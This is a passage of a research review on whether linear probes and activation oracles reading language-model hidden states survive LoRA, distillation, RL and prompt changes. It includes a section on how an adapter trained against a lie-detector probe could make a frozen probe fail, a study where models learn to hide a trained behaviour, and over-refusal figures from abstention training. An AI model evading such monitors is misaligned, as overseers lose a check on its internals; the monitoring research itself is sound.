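The ordinary probes' losses are much harder to reconcile with Duan's results, in which XSTest was the most stable of the four tasks. Different ways of averaging may explain some of the conflict. Duan reports medians, while Bakker and Louizos average over the six layers, so a few badly affected layers would change their figure more. In their quantised 3B model, for example, a loss of 2.3 to 3.6 points was concentrated in one layer. Duan's figure also covers adapters for instruction following and privacy, which may disturb the distinction XSTest measures less than refusal training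 does. Only the 7B model appears in both studies. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests kept most of their separation after distillation, which is closer to Duan's result. The safest conclusion is that an XSTest probe can remain stable under one LoRA adapter but degrade under another.

The global anchored probes did much better, and on the 7B model none lost as much as five points in any run. It's less clear whether the anchors caused this, because each ordinary probe uses one layer while the global anchored probe uses six. The local anchored probe, which also uses one layer, did worse than the ordinary probe on the 7B model. The experiment doesn't include an ordinary probe trained on all six layers joined together, which would make the comparison fairer.

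Two variations suggest that the benefit depends on implementation details. When Bakker and Louizos used the cosine instead of the angle, the global probe's losses on the 3B model rose to between 6.3 and 7.7 points. They also ran the anchors through the updated model, in the hope that anchors and prompts would drift together and keep the angles the same. This usually helped the local probes, but the global probe's loss on the 3B model with LoRA and 512 examples grew from 3.6 to 6.5 points.

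### A truth probe after training on false documents

In both of these experiments, the adapter doesn't change which labels are correct. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) studied a case where training changes what the model treats as true. They trained LoRA adapters on synthetic documents about an invented AI system, to make the model believe the documents and imitate the behaviour in them. The four behaviours included self-promotion and a special concern for animal welfare.

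The experiments used two methods to adapt the instruction-tuned model with LoRA. The usual method trains the adapter directly on that model. The alternative, called grafting, trains the adapter on the pretrained-only model and then adds it to the instruction-tuned one.

To check for side effects, Nutter and colleagues trained linear probes on the unmodified instruction-tuned models to separate true statements from false ones about cities, translations, numbers and general facts. Probes trained on three of these topics and tested on the fourth had an average AUC of 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B. They then applied the frozen probes to the adapted models in two tests. One used factual statements unrelated to the documents, preceded by a generic system prompt. The other used statements about whether something exists, such as Marie Curie, Narnia or the made-up company Orrenhaus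 Labs. The table gives AUCs averaged over the four behaviours.

| Adapter | Qwen, factual statements | Qwen, real or not | Llama, factual statements | Llama, real or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | 0.844 | 0.984 | 0.843 |
| Grafted | 0.934 | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.829 |
| Trained directly | 0.893 | 0.649 | 0.950 | 0.819 |

Directly trained adapters lowered probe scores more than grafted ones did, and the scores fell further for Qwen than for Llama. The factual statements appear to be the ones the probe was trained on, since the unmodified models score 1.000 on them in the prompt format that the paper calls "plain". The first and third columns therefore probably overstate how well the probe works on new facts, although they can still show relative changes.

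The drop in AUC from 0.844 to 0.649 may partly reflect a change in the model rather than a failure of the probe. After direct training, Qwen's own answers also distinguished real things from made-up ones less clearly. The average gap between the probabilities of being real that it assigned to the two groups shrank from 87 to 31 percentage points. If the model now represents Orrenhaus Labs much as it represents a real company, a working truth probe should give it a higher score, and the AUC measured against the facts should fall. The smaller drop on unrelated factual statements suggests that the probe itself has also become less reliable. Refitting the probe, or using labels based on each model's own answers, would help separate the two effects.

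A frozen probe can perform better after the model is trained. In one version of the experiment, further training on chat transcripts taught the models to hide the new behaviour. The Qwen probe's AUC for separating real things from fictional and made-up ones was then about 0.91 with either method, higher than before any training. The paper clearly describes the document adapters as LoRA, so the results in the table are more relevant here.

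The same experiments suggest that the size of an adapter's update matters more than its rank, as in the drift measurements. For one behaviour, Nutter and colleagues raised the adapter's rank to 128 and then 256. With direct training, the AUC on factual statements was 0.876 at the original rank, 0.863 at 128 and 0.867 at 256, so rank made little difference. In another variation, they put a special tag in front of every training document, which reduced how strongly the models expressed the behaviour in ordinary use. With the tag, the AUC after direct training was 0.955, close to the unmodified model's 0.975. Multiplying these adapters' updates by 1.5 lowered it to 0.870.

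### Readers for one adapter applied to another

Someone who runs several adapters on one base model could train a probe on one and apply it to the rest. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this kind of transfer with an activation oracle instead of a probe. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's hidden states as input and answers questions about them in words.

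One experiment used LoRA to train copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model has a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", that it must not say. The oracles were also LoRA-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B. Each was trained on the hidden states of the original model, of a copy with the same secret word as the copy it was tested on, or of a copy with a different word. The table shows how often the oracles named the secret word, for copies that give helpful hints and were trained only on the game.

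| Oracle's training model | Named the secret word | Named it or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Copy with a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Copy with the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle from the base model transferred best. Training on a matching copy worsened transfer, apparently because the oracle learned not to output the one word that was always present in its training data. Bersia and Gaintseva report that linear probes could still detect the word inside these oracles, so the information had reached them but did not appear in their answers.

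This result doesn't tell us much about how a linear probe would transfer between adapters, because a probe has no vocabulary to suppress. But it suggests caution about refitting. A reader trained on the adapted model is the natural upper bound only if its training data vary enough in the property of interest. If an adapter refuses nearly everything, a refit refusal probe would similarly have too few examples of non-refusal.

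Bersia and Gaintseva also trained linear probes on the copies' hidden states, and the probes identified the secret word almost perfectly. As they point out, the training and test sets contained examples from the same copies. Each copy has only one secret word, so a probe could succeed by recognising the adapter, in which case its accuracy would not be evidence of how the model represents the word. Testing transfer would require training the probes on some copies and evaluating them on others with the same secret words.

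### Adapters trained against a probe

The guessing-game copies learned to keep a word out of their replies. Their training didn't penalise hidden states that revealed the word, so it's not surprising that probes and oracles could still find it. This changes if the training objective includes the probe's own score, for example when a developer rewards a model for low scores from a lie detector. None of the adapters in these experiments was trained this way, so the rest of this argument is theoretical.

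Hidden states ordinarily drift mostly perpendicular to the probe direction. But if the training objective penalises the score w·h′ + b, its gradient pushes them along w, and a small change is enough to make the frozen probe fail. Suppose the average positive example lies at (1, 1) and the average negative one at (−1, −1), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and the frozen probe reads only the first coordinate. Its AUC is 0.92. If an adapter moves the positives by −1 and the negatives by +1 along that coordinate, the averages become (0, 1) and (0, −1). The frozen probe's AUC falls to 0.5, although each example has moved by only one standard deviation.

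The second coordinate still separates the classes, so a refit probe gets 0.92. Realignment might also work, because a map fitted on paired hidden states can use the second coordinate to reconstruct the first, but it would need alignment prompts on which the adapter hides the information. If the developer also retrains the probe throughout training and penalises each new version, the adapter has to remove the information from every direction that a linear probe could use, so refitting would fail too.

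A frozen probe that works well on ordinary adapters may therefore still fail on an adapter trained against it. Developers who want to keep a probe as an independent check should leave its score out of the training objective.

### Correctness and known/unknown probes

None of these experiments trains a correctness probe or a known/unknown probe on a base model and then applies it to the same model with a LoRA adapter. Duan's labels describe prompts, Nutter and colleagues' labels describe facts about the world, and the secret words are part of a game.

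The closest evidence is another part of Bakker and Louizos's study, in which they moved correctness probes between separately trained models. For this they used global anchored probes, which combined every layer, read the first 128 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem and predicted whether the final answer would be right. The labels came from each model's own solutions. A probe trained and tested on the same model had an average AUC of 0.818. A probe from one of the other three models, chosen without labels from the target model, had 0.780, about the same as an ordinary probe trained on the target (0.779).

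The transfer failed on a fifth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUC of 0.524. A probe trained on that model reached 0.787, so information about correctness was available but the transferred probe did not detect it.

An adapted model is usually far more similar to its base than two separately trained models are to each other. It would be a little surprising if an anchored correctness probe could transfer from Llama to Qwen but a correctness probe could not work after a mild adapter was added. Ordinary probes don't have anchors, though, and they performed at chance when Bakker and Louizos moved trivia and safety probes directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth.

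A correctness probe may also do worse than Duan's monitors. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' correctness probes had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.83 on held-out trivia questions, all below the typical base AUC of even Duan's weakest monitor. Some would not have met Duan's entry requirement of 0.75, and the typical loss from LoRA would leave a probe that starts at 0.75 barely above the failure line. If LoRA also changed which questions the model answers correctly, that would add to the loss.

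## Frozen probes after other kinds of training and prompt change

Besides using LoRA, developers change a model's behavior by retraining it on a stronger model's outputs, rewarding it for working code, or changing only the prompt. Testing frozen probes after these changes helps show which of the LoRA results are specific to LoRA. These tests are also relevant to a conflict in the LoRA results, where XSTest probes stayed stable in one study and failed in another.

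### Distilled and chat versions of four models

Tsatsos trained probes on four pretrained-only models and applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its model. The successors were the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, training the same pretrained model on 800,000 samples curated with its larger model R1.

Tsatsos trained the probes to separate the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest from its 250 safe ones. The two classes share alarming words, so "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe while "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each containing a safe type and its unsafe counterpart, and always tested on a group held out of training. Each probe was a logistic regression on hidden states averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt, with no chat template.

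In the table, rotation is the angle between the old and new safety directions, which run from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

| Original model (AUC) | Successor | Rotation | Frozen AUC | Refit AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Chat | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
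| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Chat | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Chat | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Chat | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The frozen probes' AUCs changed by −0.011 to +0.027, so they worked about as well on the successors as on the original models. Refit probes had higher AUCs in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033, because the further training had made the two classes easier to separate. A frozen probe's AUC can therefore rise and still be lower than a refit probe's, as happened with the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B.

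The estimates are also not precise to three decimals. The reported intervals are too narrow because any two of the eight training sets share six of their seven groups, and even the reported interval for the distilled Math model extends to a loss of 0.045. Averages can also hide larger losses on particular topics. When Tsatsos fixed a single layer for Llama-3.1-8B, the distilled model's AUC fell by 0.019 on average but by 0.125 on prompts about historical events.

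A small LoRA adapter evidently doesn't guarantee a small drift in hidden states. After training one adapter on one task, Wu measured a drift of roughly 25% to 45% just before the output layer. That overlaps with the drift from distillation, which we might expect to be much larger. The distilled models' hidden states had average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 with the original ones, which is a drift of about 28% to 65% if the vectors kept their length. The comparison is loose because the models, layers and prompts all differ.

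Earlier work on chat training is mostly consistent with Tsatsos's results. Tsatsos reports that Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found that linear probes trained on pretrained-only models often carry over to the chat versions. Kissane and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder trained on pretrained-only Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's next-word prediction performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. But for the first Gemma 2B model, the autoencoder trained on the pretrained-only version reconstructed the chat model's hidden states poorly.

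### Is the rotation specific to safety?

To test whether the turn of 30° to 35° meant that distillation had changed how the models represent harmful requests, Tsatsos measured how far 38 other directions turned. Thirty-five came from dividing the eight prompt groups into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three came from splitting the prompts by whether they opened with "How", by capital letters later in the prompt, and by length.

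These directions turned by similar amounts. In three of the four distilled models, the safety direction turned further than the directions for all 35 group splits, and in the Math model it turned less than all of them. The cosines differed by only about 0.01. The direction for prompt length turned further than the safety direction in every model. Distillation seems to turn most directions by about this much, so the angle isn't evidence that it affected safety in particular.

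The same comparison would be useful for LoRA. If a safety adapter rotated the safety direction by 30° and the prompt-length direction by only 5°, that would suggest a targeted change, but rotating both by 30° would not.

The angle also poorly predicted how much separation (d′) the frozen probe lost. On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept more separation than the cosine formula predicts, and Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions that don't affect the probe's output. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, the frozen probe lost more than predicted. Its separation was 12% lower than the refit probe's, whereas the formula predicts a loss of about 5% for a 17° rotation.

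Comparing the probes' weights is even less reliable, because two regularised probes can differ even when the underlying class directions agree. For the distilled models, the weights of the original and refit probes had cosines of 0.67 to 0.77, or angles of about 40° to 48°. Tsatsos did not measure how much two probes trained on the same model would differ, so we can't tell how much of the angle comes from distillation.

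### A second test set and its thresholds

The training and test prompts both came from XSTest, so Tsatsos also tested the probes on prompts from other sources. OR-Bench, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, provided 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones, and Alpaca provided 500 ordinary instructions.

On the original models, the probes separated OR-Bench's toxic prompts from its benign ones with AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840, well below their results on XSTest. A text-only classifier trained on XSTest scored 0.640. The probes beat it by 0.03 to 0.20, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest. Applying the probes to the successor models changed their AUCs by −0.015 to +0.053. They therefore transferred well between models again, and changing the prompts lowered the AUCs more than changing the model did.

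With the threshold at zero, the original probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of the Alpaca instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, so they evidently detect alarming prompts as well as harmful ones. This may partly explain why they transfer so well, since a model that has learned to reason or chat still has to represent how a prompt sounds. The same explanation doesn't apply to a correctness probe, because its label depends on what the model itself can do.

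Thresholds failed to carry over both to a new prompt set on the same model and to distilled models. A threshold that catches 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, which get lower scores. On the distilled models, the same probes at the same zero threshold flagged 38% to 68% of the benign but alarming prompts, up from 29% to 42%. AUC fell by no more than 0.015, so checking it alone would have missed this large rise in false alarms. This looks like the score shift that Shire and Kim found in instruction-tuned Mistral.

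### Reinforcement learning on code

Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for its own outputs instead of on examples to imitate. Tsatsos tried some models trained this way in a preliminary run, but their hidden states had moved by only 0.6% to 1.8% of their original length, and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Such a small change is a weak test of whether a probe still works after training, and Tsatsos left these models out of the main study.

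Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found a clear loss in another model. They used a series of checkpoints from Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, a model trained on rewards for code. Their task tests whether a model can keep track of pairs. An invented example is a prompt that lists "Anna: paint, Boris: cook", continues with irrelevant text and ends with "The task for Boris is:". A probe at the last token predicts the right task from 25 candidates.

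During training, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the starting model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 lost, a recovery fraction of 0.52. Duan's median recovery fraction after LoRA and similar updates was 0.981. If both figures are right, training on code rewards made the pairs harder to read with any linear probe, while LoRA mostly did not have this effect on the properties that Duan's monitors detect.

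This comparison needs caution because the result is accuracy with 25 classes, not AUC with two, and a shift affects the two measures differently. A 25-way probe has separate weights w_c for each class c and picks the class with the highest score. If every hidden state moves by the same vector s, the score for class c changes by w_c·s, which differs between classes. A pure shift can therefore change which class scores highest and lower accuracy. The same shift leaves a two-class AUC unchanged because it adds the same constant to every example's score. The 0.078 that refitting recovered may therefore come from a shift, a rotation or both, and Ravulapalli and Chadha do not claim to separate rotation from loss.

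The refit result is also less certain than the frozen one, because elsewhere in the same paper a refit probe shows no detectable trend over the same kind of training. The frozen and refit results may come from different sets of checkpoints. The paper describes five checkpoints, but its p-value for the frozen probe's unbroken decline, 0.0004, is what an exact test gives for seven. The checkpoints all come from one training run, and the raw data for this part are not in the public release.

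Across the two sets of models, the name of a training method does not reliably predict whether a probe will keep working. "Reinforcement learning" covers both a drift of about 1% that left one probe unaffected and a change that lowered another probe's accuracy by 15 points. "LoRA" covers an equally wide range of changes.

### Changing the prompt and leaving the weights alone

A frozen probe can fail even when nobody has trained the model. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, adapted instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to label online comments as toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or attacking an identity group. They kept all the weights fixed and changed only the context, in three ways:

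- GEPA, a search method that uses a language model to rewrite the written instruction;
- prompt tuning, which learns a set of vectors and places them before the embedded text;
- prefix tuning, which learns extra keys and values for every attention layer to read.

The probe was a logistic regression trained on 8,000 comments, using the hidden state at the last prompt token under the original instruction. Its F1 score compares the predicted and true labels for each comment and counts a correct prediction of "no labels" as 1. Depending on the layer and setting, the probe scored 0.77 to 0.83 on the original hidden states but 0.16 to 0.73 on the adapted ones. Refit probes scored 0.74 to 0.80, so nearly all the information was still linearly readable.

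Some of these scores are very low. About a third of the comments have no labels, so a probe that never predicts any would score about 0.33. A probe that scores 0.16 must be assigning many wrong labels, as we would expect if a shift had pushed most comments over a threshold. F1 depends on the threshold, so without AUCs we can't tell how well the probes still rank the comments.

Aleksandrov and colleagues then added a control prompt, padded to a matching length with text not optimised for the task. The padding made the model slightly worse at labelling, yet it too degraded the frozen probe and produced the same kind of drift. In the table, the "common" share is the squared length of the average displacement divided by the average squared length, so it would be 100% if every comment's hidden state moved by the same vector.

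| Change to the context | Cosine with original, layer 18 | Common share, layer 6 | Common share, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.961 | 95% | 48% |
| GEPA | 0.902 | 96% | 64% |
| Prompt tuning | 0.830 | 97% | 57% |
| Prefix tuning | 0.497 | 98% | 68% |

At layer 6, nearly all of the drift is a shift common to all inputs, which can make a fixed threshold inaccurate but leaves AUC unchanged. This shift does not seem to cause the adapted model's improvement on the task. Adding the average displacement from prefix tuning to the unadapted model's hidden states recovered about 2% of the gain in task performance, and adding a random vector of the same length recovered just as much.

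A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything. The LoRA equivalent of padding would be an adapter trained on unrelated text until its drift matches that of the adapter under study. If the probe fails on both, its failure is not evidence of an effect specific to safety or abstention training. Duan's adapter for general instruction following is close to such a control, but Duan did not match the size of the drift.

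Padding also matters more directly for adapters that come with a new system prompt. If the frozen probe fails, the extra text alone may be the cause. Running the base model with the new system prompt and no adapter would show how much of the failure comes from the text.

### Why XSTest probes survived in some studies and failed in another

Duan's XSTest probes performed almost as well after LoRA training as before, which matches what Tsatsos found with heavier training. In Bakker and Louizos's experiment, however, similar probes lost 5 to 10 points of AUC. If those probes also started near 0.99, as Duan's did, they would have lost between a third and almost half of their d′, making the conflict larger than the AUC figures suggest. Duan's median loss, over quantised and adapted models together, was about 8% of d′, and Tsatsos's frozen probes fell 1% to 12% short of refit ones.

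| | Tsatsos | Duan | Bakker and Louizos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Four pretrained-only Qwen and Llama models | Gemma-2-2B-it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Change | Distillation or chat training | LoRA and QLoRA on instructions, safety or privacy | LoRA and QLoRA on refusals |
| Position | Average of last eight tokens, raw text | Last token, with chat template | Last token of the prompt |
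| Layers | Chosen on training data | Six fixed layers | The same six |
| Change in AUC | −0.011 to +0.027 | −0.005 (median, including quantised models) | −0.048 to −0.098 (means) |

Layer choice doesn't explain much. Duan and Bakker and Louizos used the same six layers. Tsatsos chose layers that worked well on the training data, but that isn't why those probes stayed stable, since a sweep over every layer of all eight successors, using mean-difference probes, found no loss above 0.030.

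The difference between medians and means could matter more. We can estimate its effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that both LoRA studies used. About 50 of Duan's XSTest tests showed a drop of 0.05 or more. Even if all 50 were among the 210 tests on Qwen with an adapter, they would make up only 24% of them. For the mean loss to reach 0.05 with the other tests unchanged, each of the 50 would have to lose about 0.21. Duan's figures allow this, since no XSTest probe started far above 0.99 or ended below 0.70, but the damage would have to be concentrated in one model, which is unlikely.

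Pooling and the chat template are more plausible reasons for the gap between Tsatsos and Bakker and Louizos. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied where in the prompt the effects of chat training appear. He asked models whether a German text came from a human or an AI, and copied hidden states between pretrained-only models and their fine-tuned versions at selected token positions. From the middle layers onward, copying the states at the positions after the text, which hold the question and the answer cue, carried over the change in the models' answers, while copying the states of the text itself did not. In earlier layers, the text positions contributed in one of the two models.

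Tsatsos's probe averages over the end of the prompt's own text, with no question or template after it, so it may read positions that further training changes little. Tsatsos also ran the chat models without their chat format, so the result may not hold in normal use. But Duan's probes were also stable, and they read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where Laubrock's finding would lead us to expect more change. Token position can't explain why the two LoRA studies disagree.

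The choice of model can't fully explain it either. Bakker and Louizos's 3B model lost more than their 7B model, so the model probably has some influence, but the 7B model still lost 4.8 to 8.1 points.

The most obvious remaining explanation is the training data. Bakker and Louizos trained their adapters only on refusals and ordinary answers, and the refusals were short and nearly identical. The model has to choose between beginning a refusal and beginning an answer at the last token of the prompt, so this training acts directly on the hidden state that the probe reads. Training on privacy rewriting or general instructions should change that state less. Duan's harmfulness probes degraded mainly under safety training, which fits this account.

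The XSTest probes do not fit this as well. In Duan's repair experiment, which used a privacy adapter and two safety-style updates, the probes' median loss was between 0.001 and 0.010 for every update. Safety training alone is therefore not enough to break an XSTest probe. Whether a probe breaks may depend on the wording of the refusals, the learning rate or the choice of adapted matrices, but neither study varies these one at a time.

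The probes may also differ. XSTest has only 450 prompts, and a hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions. With so many more weights than examples, many directions separate the training prompts perfectly, and the penalty on large weights determines which one logistic regression finds. Two probes with the same AUC on the base model could therefore respond quite differently to the same drift. Duan's AUC of 0.993 is well above the 0.88 to 0.93 that Tsatsos got by holding out whole prompt types, which suggests the split may affect what the probes learn.

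Testing Duan's probes on Bakker and Louizos's adapters would largely explain why the results differ. If the probes failed, the cause would be how the adapters were trained, and if they still worked, it would be how the probes were fitted.

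## What training a model to say "I don't know" does to known/unknown representations

Abstention training ties a model's behaviour to the property that a known/unknown probe reads. It can change the hidden states, what the model knows and when the model is willing to answer, and any of these can lower a frozen probe's AUC. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set.
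2. Compare its answers with the reference answers.
3. Keep the reference answer as the target for each question it got right, and use "I don't know" as the target for each one it got wrong.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the mixture.

A model that says A. A. Milne was born in 1892 would therefore get "I don't know" as its target for that question.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced this way of sorting questions in *R-Tuning*. Their main method, however, keeps the reference answer and adds "I am sure" if the original model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. Replacing the answer is only a variant in their paper, but it has become the usual form. They tested three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on questions that have no answer, such as questions about invented concepts. The R-Tuned models refused 87% to 99% of these questions, compared with 1% to 35% for models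 with ordinary fine-tuning. These figures cover only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

Luck can distort a correctness label based on a single answer per question. Zhang and colleagues also tried sampling ten answers per question and marking as uncertain the half of the questions whose answers disagreed most. This method sorts the questions without reference answers, but it always marks half of them as uncertain, however much the model knows. They suggest that learning to express uncertainty puts information about confidence into the hidden states. They tested this only through the models' answers and stated confidence, so it remains a hypothesis.

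### Similar questions with opposite targets

Models trained to say "I don't know" often refuse questions they could have answered, which is known as over-refusal. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier results in which abstention training cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%, and proposes two causes of over-refusal.

The first is static conflict, where questions with similar hidden states get opposite targets. Zhu and colleagues matched each question that had an "I don't know" target with the most similar question that had kept its answer. They counted a conflict if the cosine similarity between the two last-layer hidden states was above 0.97. They report many such conflicts across models and datasets. The two groups of questions also overlapped heavily in a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that places similar points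 close together.

If two questions have almost the same hidden state, a linear probe must give them almost the same score, so static conflict would limit a probe's AUC even before abstention training. But a cosine of 0.97 doesn't show that two questions are hard to separate. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, yet a probe that reads only the second coordinate separates them. Hidden states often have a large common component, like the 10 here. A t-SNE plot can also hide a linear boundary, so a probe tested on held-out questions would have been better evidence.

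Abstention training may make a refit probe look better. The training rewards the model for distinguishing known from unknown questions at the last token of the prompt, where the reply begins. The model can do this on the training questions by memorising their targets. A refit probe should therefore be tested on questions that were in neither its own training set nor the adapter's.

To reduce static conflict, Zhu and colleagues keep the questions the model answers correctly with the most certainty and those it answers incorrectly with the least. This leaves out many questions it answers confidently but wrongly, so the model gets less training in refusing the questions on which it confabulates.

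### Questions the model learns during training

The second cause, which Zhu and colleagues call dynamic conflict, is that the model may learn to answer a question during training while the target remains "I don't know". To look for this, they briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, that it already answered correctly with near certainty. Afterwards, the model gave the right option a higher probability on 3,571 (69%) of the 5,175 MMLU questions where that probability had originally been below 0.5.

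The 69% includes rises as small as 0.05 to 0.06, so the model didn't necessarily learn that share of the answers. Only 13% of the questions that started at 0.5 or above improved, so some of the pattern could come from a general flattening of the probabilities, which raises very low values and lowers high ones. On TriviaQA, where Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, correctness rose for only 12% of the questions that started below 0.5, and sampling noise would account for some of these increases. The two experiments also used different training methods, with a rank-64 LoRA adapter for MMLU and full fine-tuning for TriviaQA.

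Even a modest dynamic conflict makes the base model's labels outdated. Suppose the base model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and training teaches it ten more. A perfect probe of the adapted model's knowledge gives one high score to the 70 questions it now knows and one low score to the other 30. Measured against the base model's labels, the probe's AUC is only 0.875, because ten of the 40 questions labeled "unknown" tie with the known ones. This lower AUC could wrongly suggest that the adapter had destroyed information.

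Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that, for measuring refusals, questions should be relabeled as known or unknown after training, and they reject scores that rely on the original labels. Relabeling again requires a prompt that makes the adapted model answer.

The paper's own method, CRaFT, applies the certainty filter and also drops failed questions if the model's correctness on them did not fall during the brief fine-tuning. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with the standard recipe answered 63.9% of questions correctly and 21.6% wrongly. With CRaFT, these figures were 53.3% and 9.6%. The paper's combined score improved, but the refusal rate rose from 14.5% to 37.1%. In this case CRaFT mainly made the model more cautious, so it's hard to see the result as a solution to over-refusal.

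### New facts and lost abstention

Fine-tuning can also remove abstention unintentionally. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on new facts about invented contracts, invented authors or recent news. They then asked the models 187 questions about other invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature from a made-up place. They had checked that the original models admit ignorance on such questions. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models still did so, according to human judges.

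| Model | New facts about | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Replay | SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Contracts | 0% | 0% | 81% | 95% |
| Llama-3-8B | Authors | 0% | 13% | 49% | 98% |
| Llama-3-8B | News | 0% | 0% | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Contracts | 0% | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Authors | 0% | 15% | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | 0% | 6% | 78% | 100% |

A rank-8 LoRA adapter was almost as harmful as full fine-tuning. "Replay" mixes examples of abstention into the training data, and SEAT is the paper's own method. All four methods taught the new facts almost perfectly.

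R-Tuning preserved abstention on at most 19% of the questions in any of these settings. Its format may be partly responsible, because a model that adds "I am unsure" after an invented answer has still given that answer, and the judges required a clear admission of ignorance.

The questions also test only whether a model abstains when asked about fictional things, not what it does when it hasn't learned a particular fact about a real person. The second case matters most for a known/unknown probe.

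### A projection of the hidden states

To look for the cause, Shen and colleagues plotted hidden states from Llama-3-8B before and after it learned the contracts. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the hidden states for the invented questions vary most, then projected the hidden states for several datasets onto those directions.

In the original model, representations of familiar facts were clearly separate from those of the invented contracts and authors. After full fine-tuning, all three groups overlapped, and LoRA also reduced the separation. The contracts should move toward the familiar facts because the model has now learned them, but questions about the invented authors should have stayed apart because the model has learned nothing about those authors.

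Shen and colleagues base this evidence on a projection and did not train a probe to check it. Principal component analysis ignores the labels, and a plot of a few components leaves out nearly all of the 4,096 dimensions. The groups could remain perfectly separable along a direction with too little variance to appear in the plot. Shen and colleagues also don't specify whether they computed the directions from the original model or from each fine-tuned one. If they used the original model, the plot has the same weakness as a frozen probe.

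The main plot uses the last token at the final layer, where the hidden state determines the first token of the reply. If the model now answers every question, those hidden states will probably become more alike even if the middle layers still separate known from unknown. Shen and colleagues also plot the other layers, but with the same kind of projection.

### The bound on lost abstention

Shen and colleagues also derive a limit on how much abstention can change for a given amount of drift. The model computes its scores for the next token by multiplying the final hidden state h by an output matrix U. Let S be a measure of abstention that depends on these scores, for example the probability of beginning with an admission of ignorance. They assume that S changes by at most L times the change in the scores. The scores themselves change by U(h′ − h), whose length is at most ‖U‖ times the length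 of the drift, where ‖U‖ is the most that U can stretch a vector. Averaging over questions that the model should decline gives

|change in average abstention| ≤ L · ‖U‖ · average of ‖h′ − h‖

If abstention falls from 1 to 0, the average drift must therefore be at least 1/(L‖U‖). Shen and colleagues conclude that a large loss of abstention requires a large drift, but how large depends on L and ‖U‖, which they don't measure. If L‖U‖ were 10, the formula would require an average drift of only 0.1. The formula also assumes that U stays the same, which is usually true for LoRA, but full fine-tuning can change U.

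The bound doesn't hold in the other direction, because hidden states can drift a long way without affecting abstention. We also can't use it to tell whether the model has lost information. If every question's hidden state shifts by the same vector, the model may stop abstaining altogether while a probe's AUC stays exactly the same.

SEAT tries to limit the drift in two ways. First, it freezes a random 80% of the parameters and trains the rest. Second, it makes a copy of each training question with a random invented name in place of the subject, and penalises the model for responding differently from the original model on the copy. The full loss is

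loss on the new facts + γ · KL(original model's predictions ‖ new model's predictions)

where KL measures how far two probability distributions differ and γ is 1. On Llama-3-8B trained on contracts, freezing alone preserved abstention on 81% of the invented questions, the penalty alone on 63%, and both together on 95%. The model with both also answered 99% of familiar factual questions correctly on average, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse.

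Shen and colleagues prove that freezing parameters lowers a worst-case limit on drift when the learning rate stays the same, but in their experiments SEAT used a learning rate two to three times higher than full fine-tuning did. Their measurements are better evidence than the proof that freezing reduces drift. As they froze more parameters, the hidden states for unfamiliar questions drifted less and hardly moved along a direction related to abstention.

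### Removing unknown claims from the training answers

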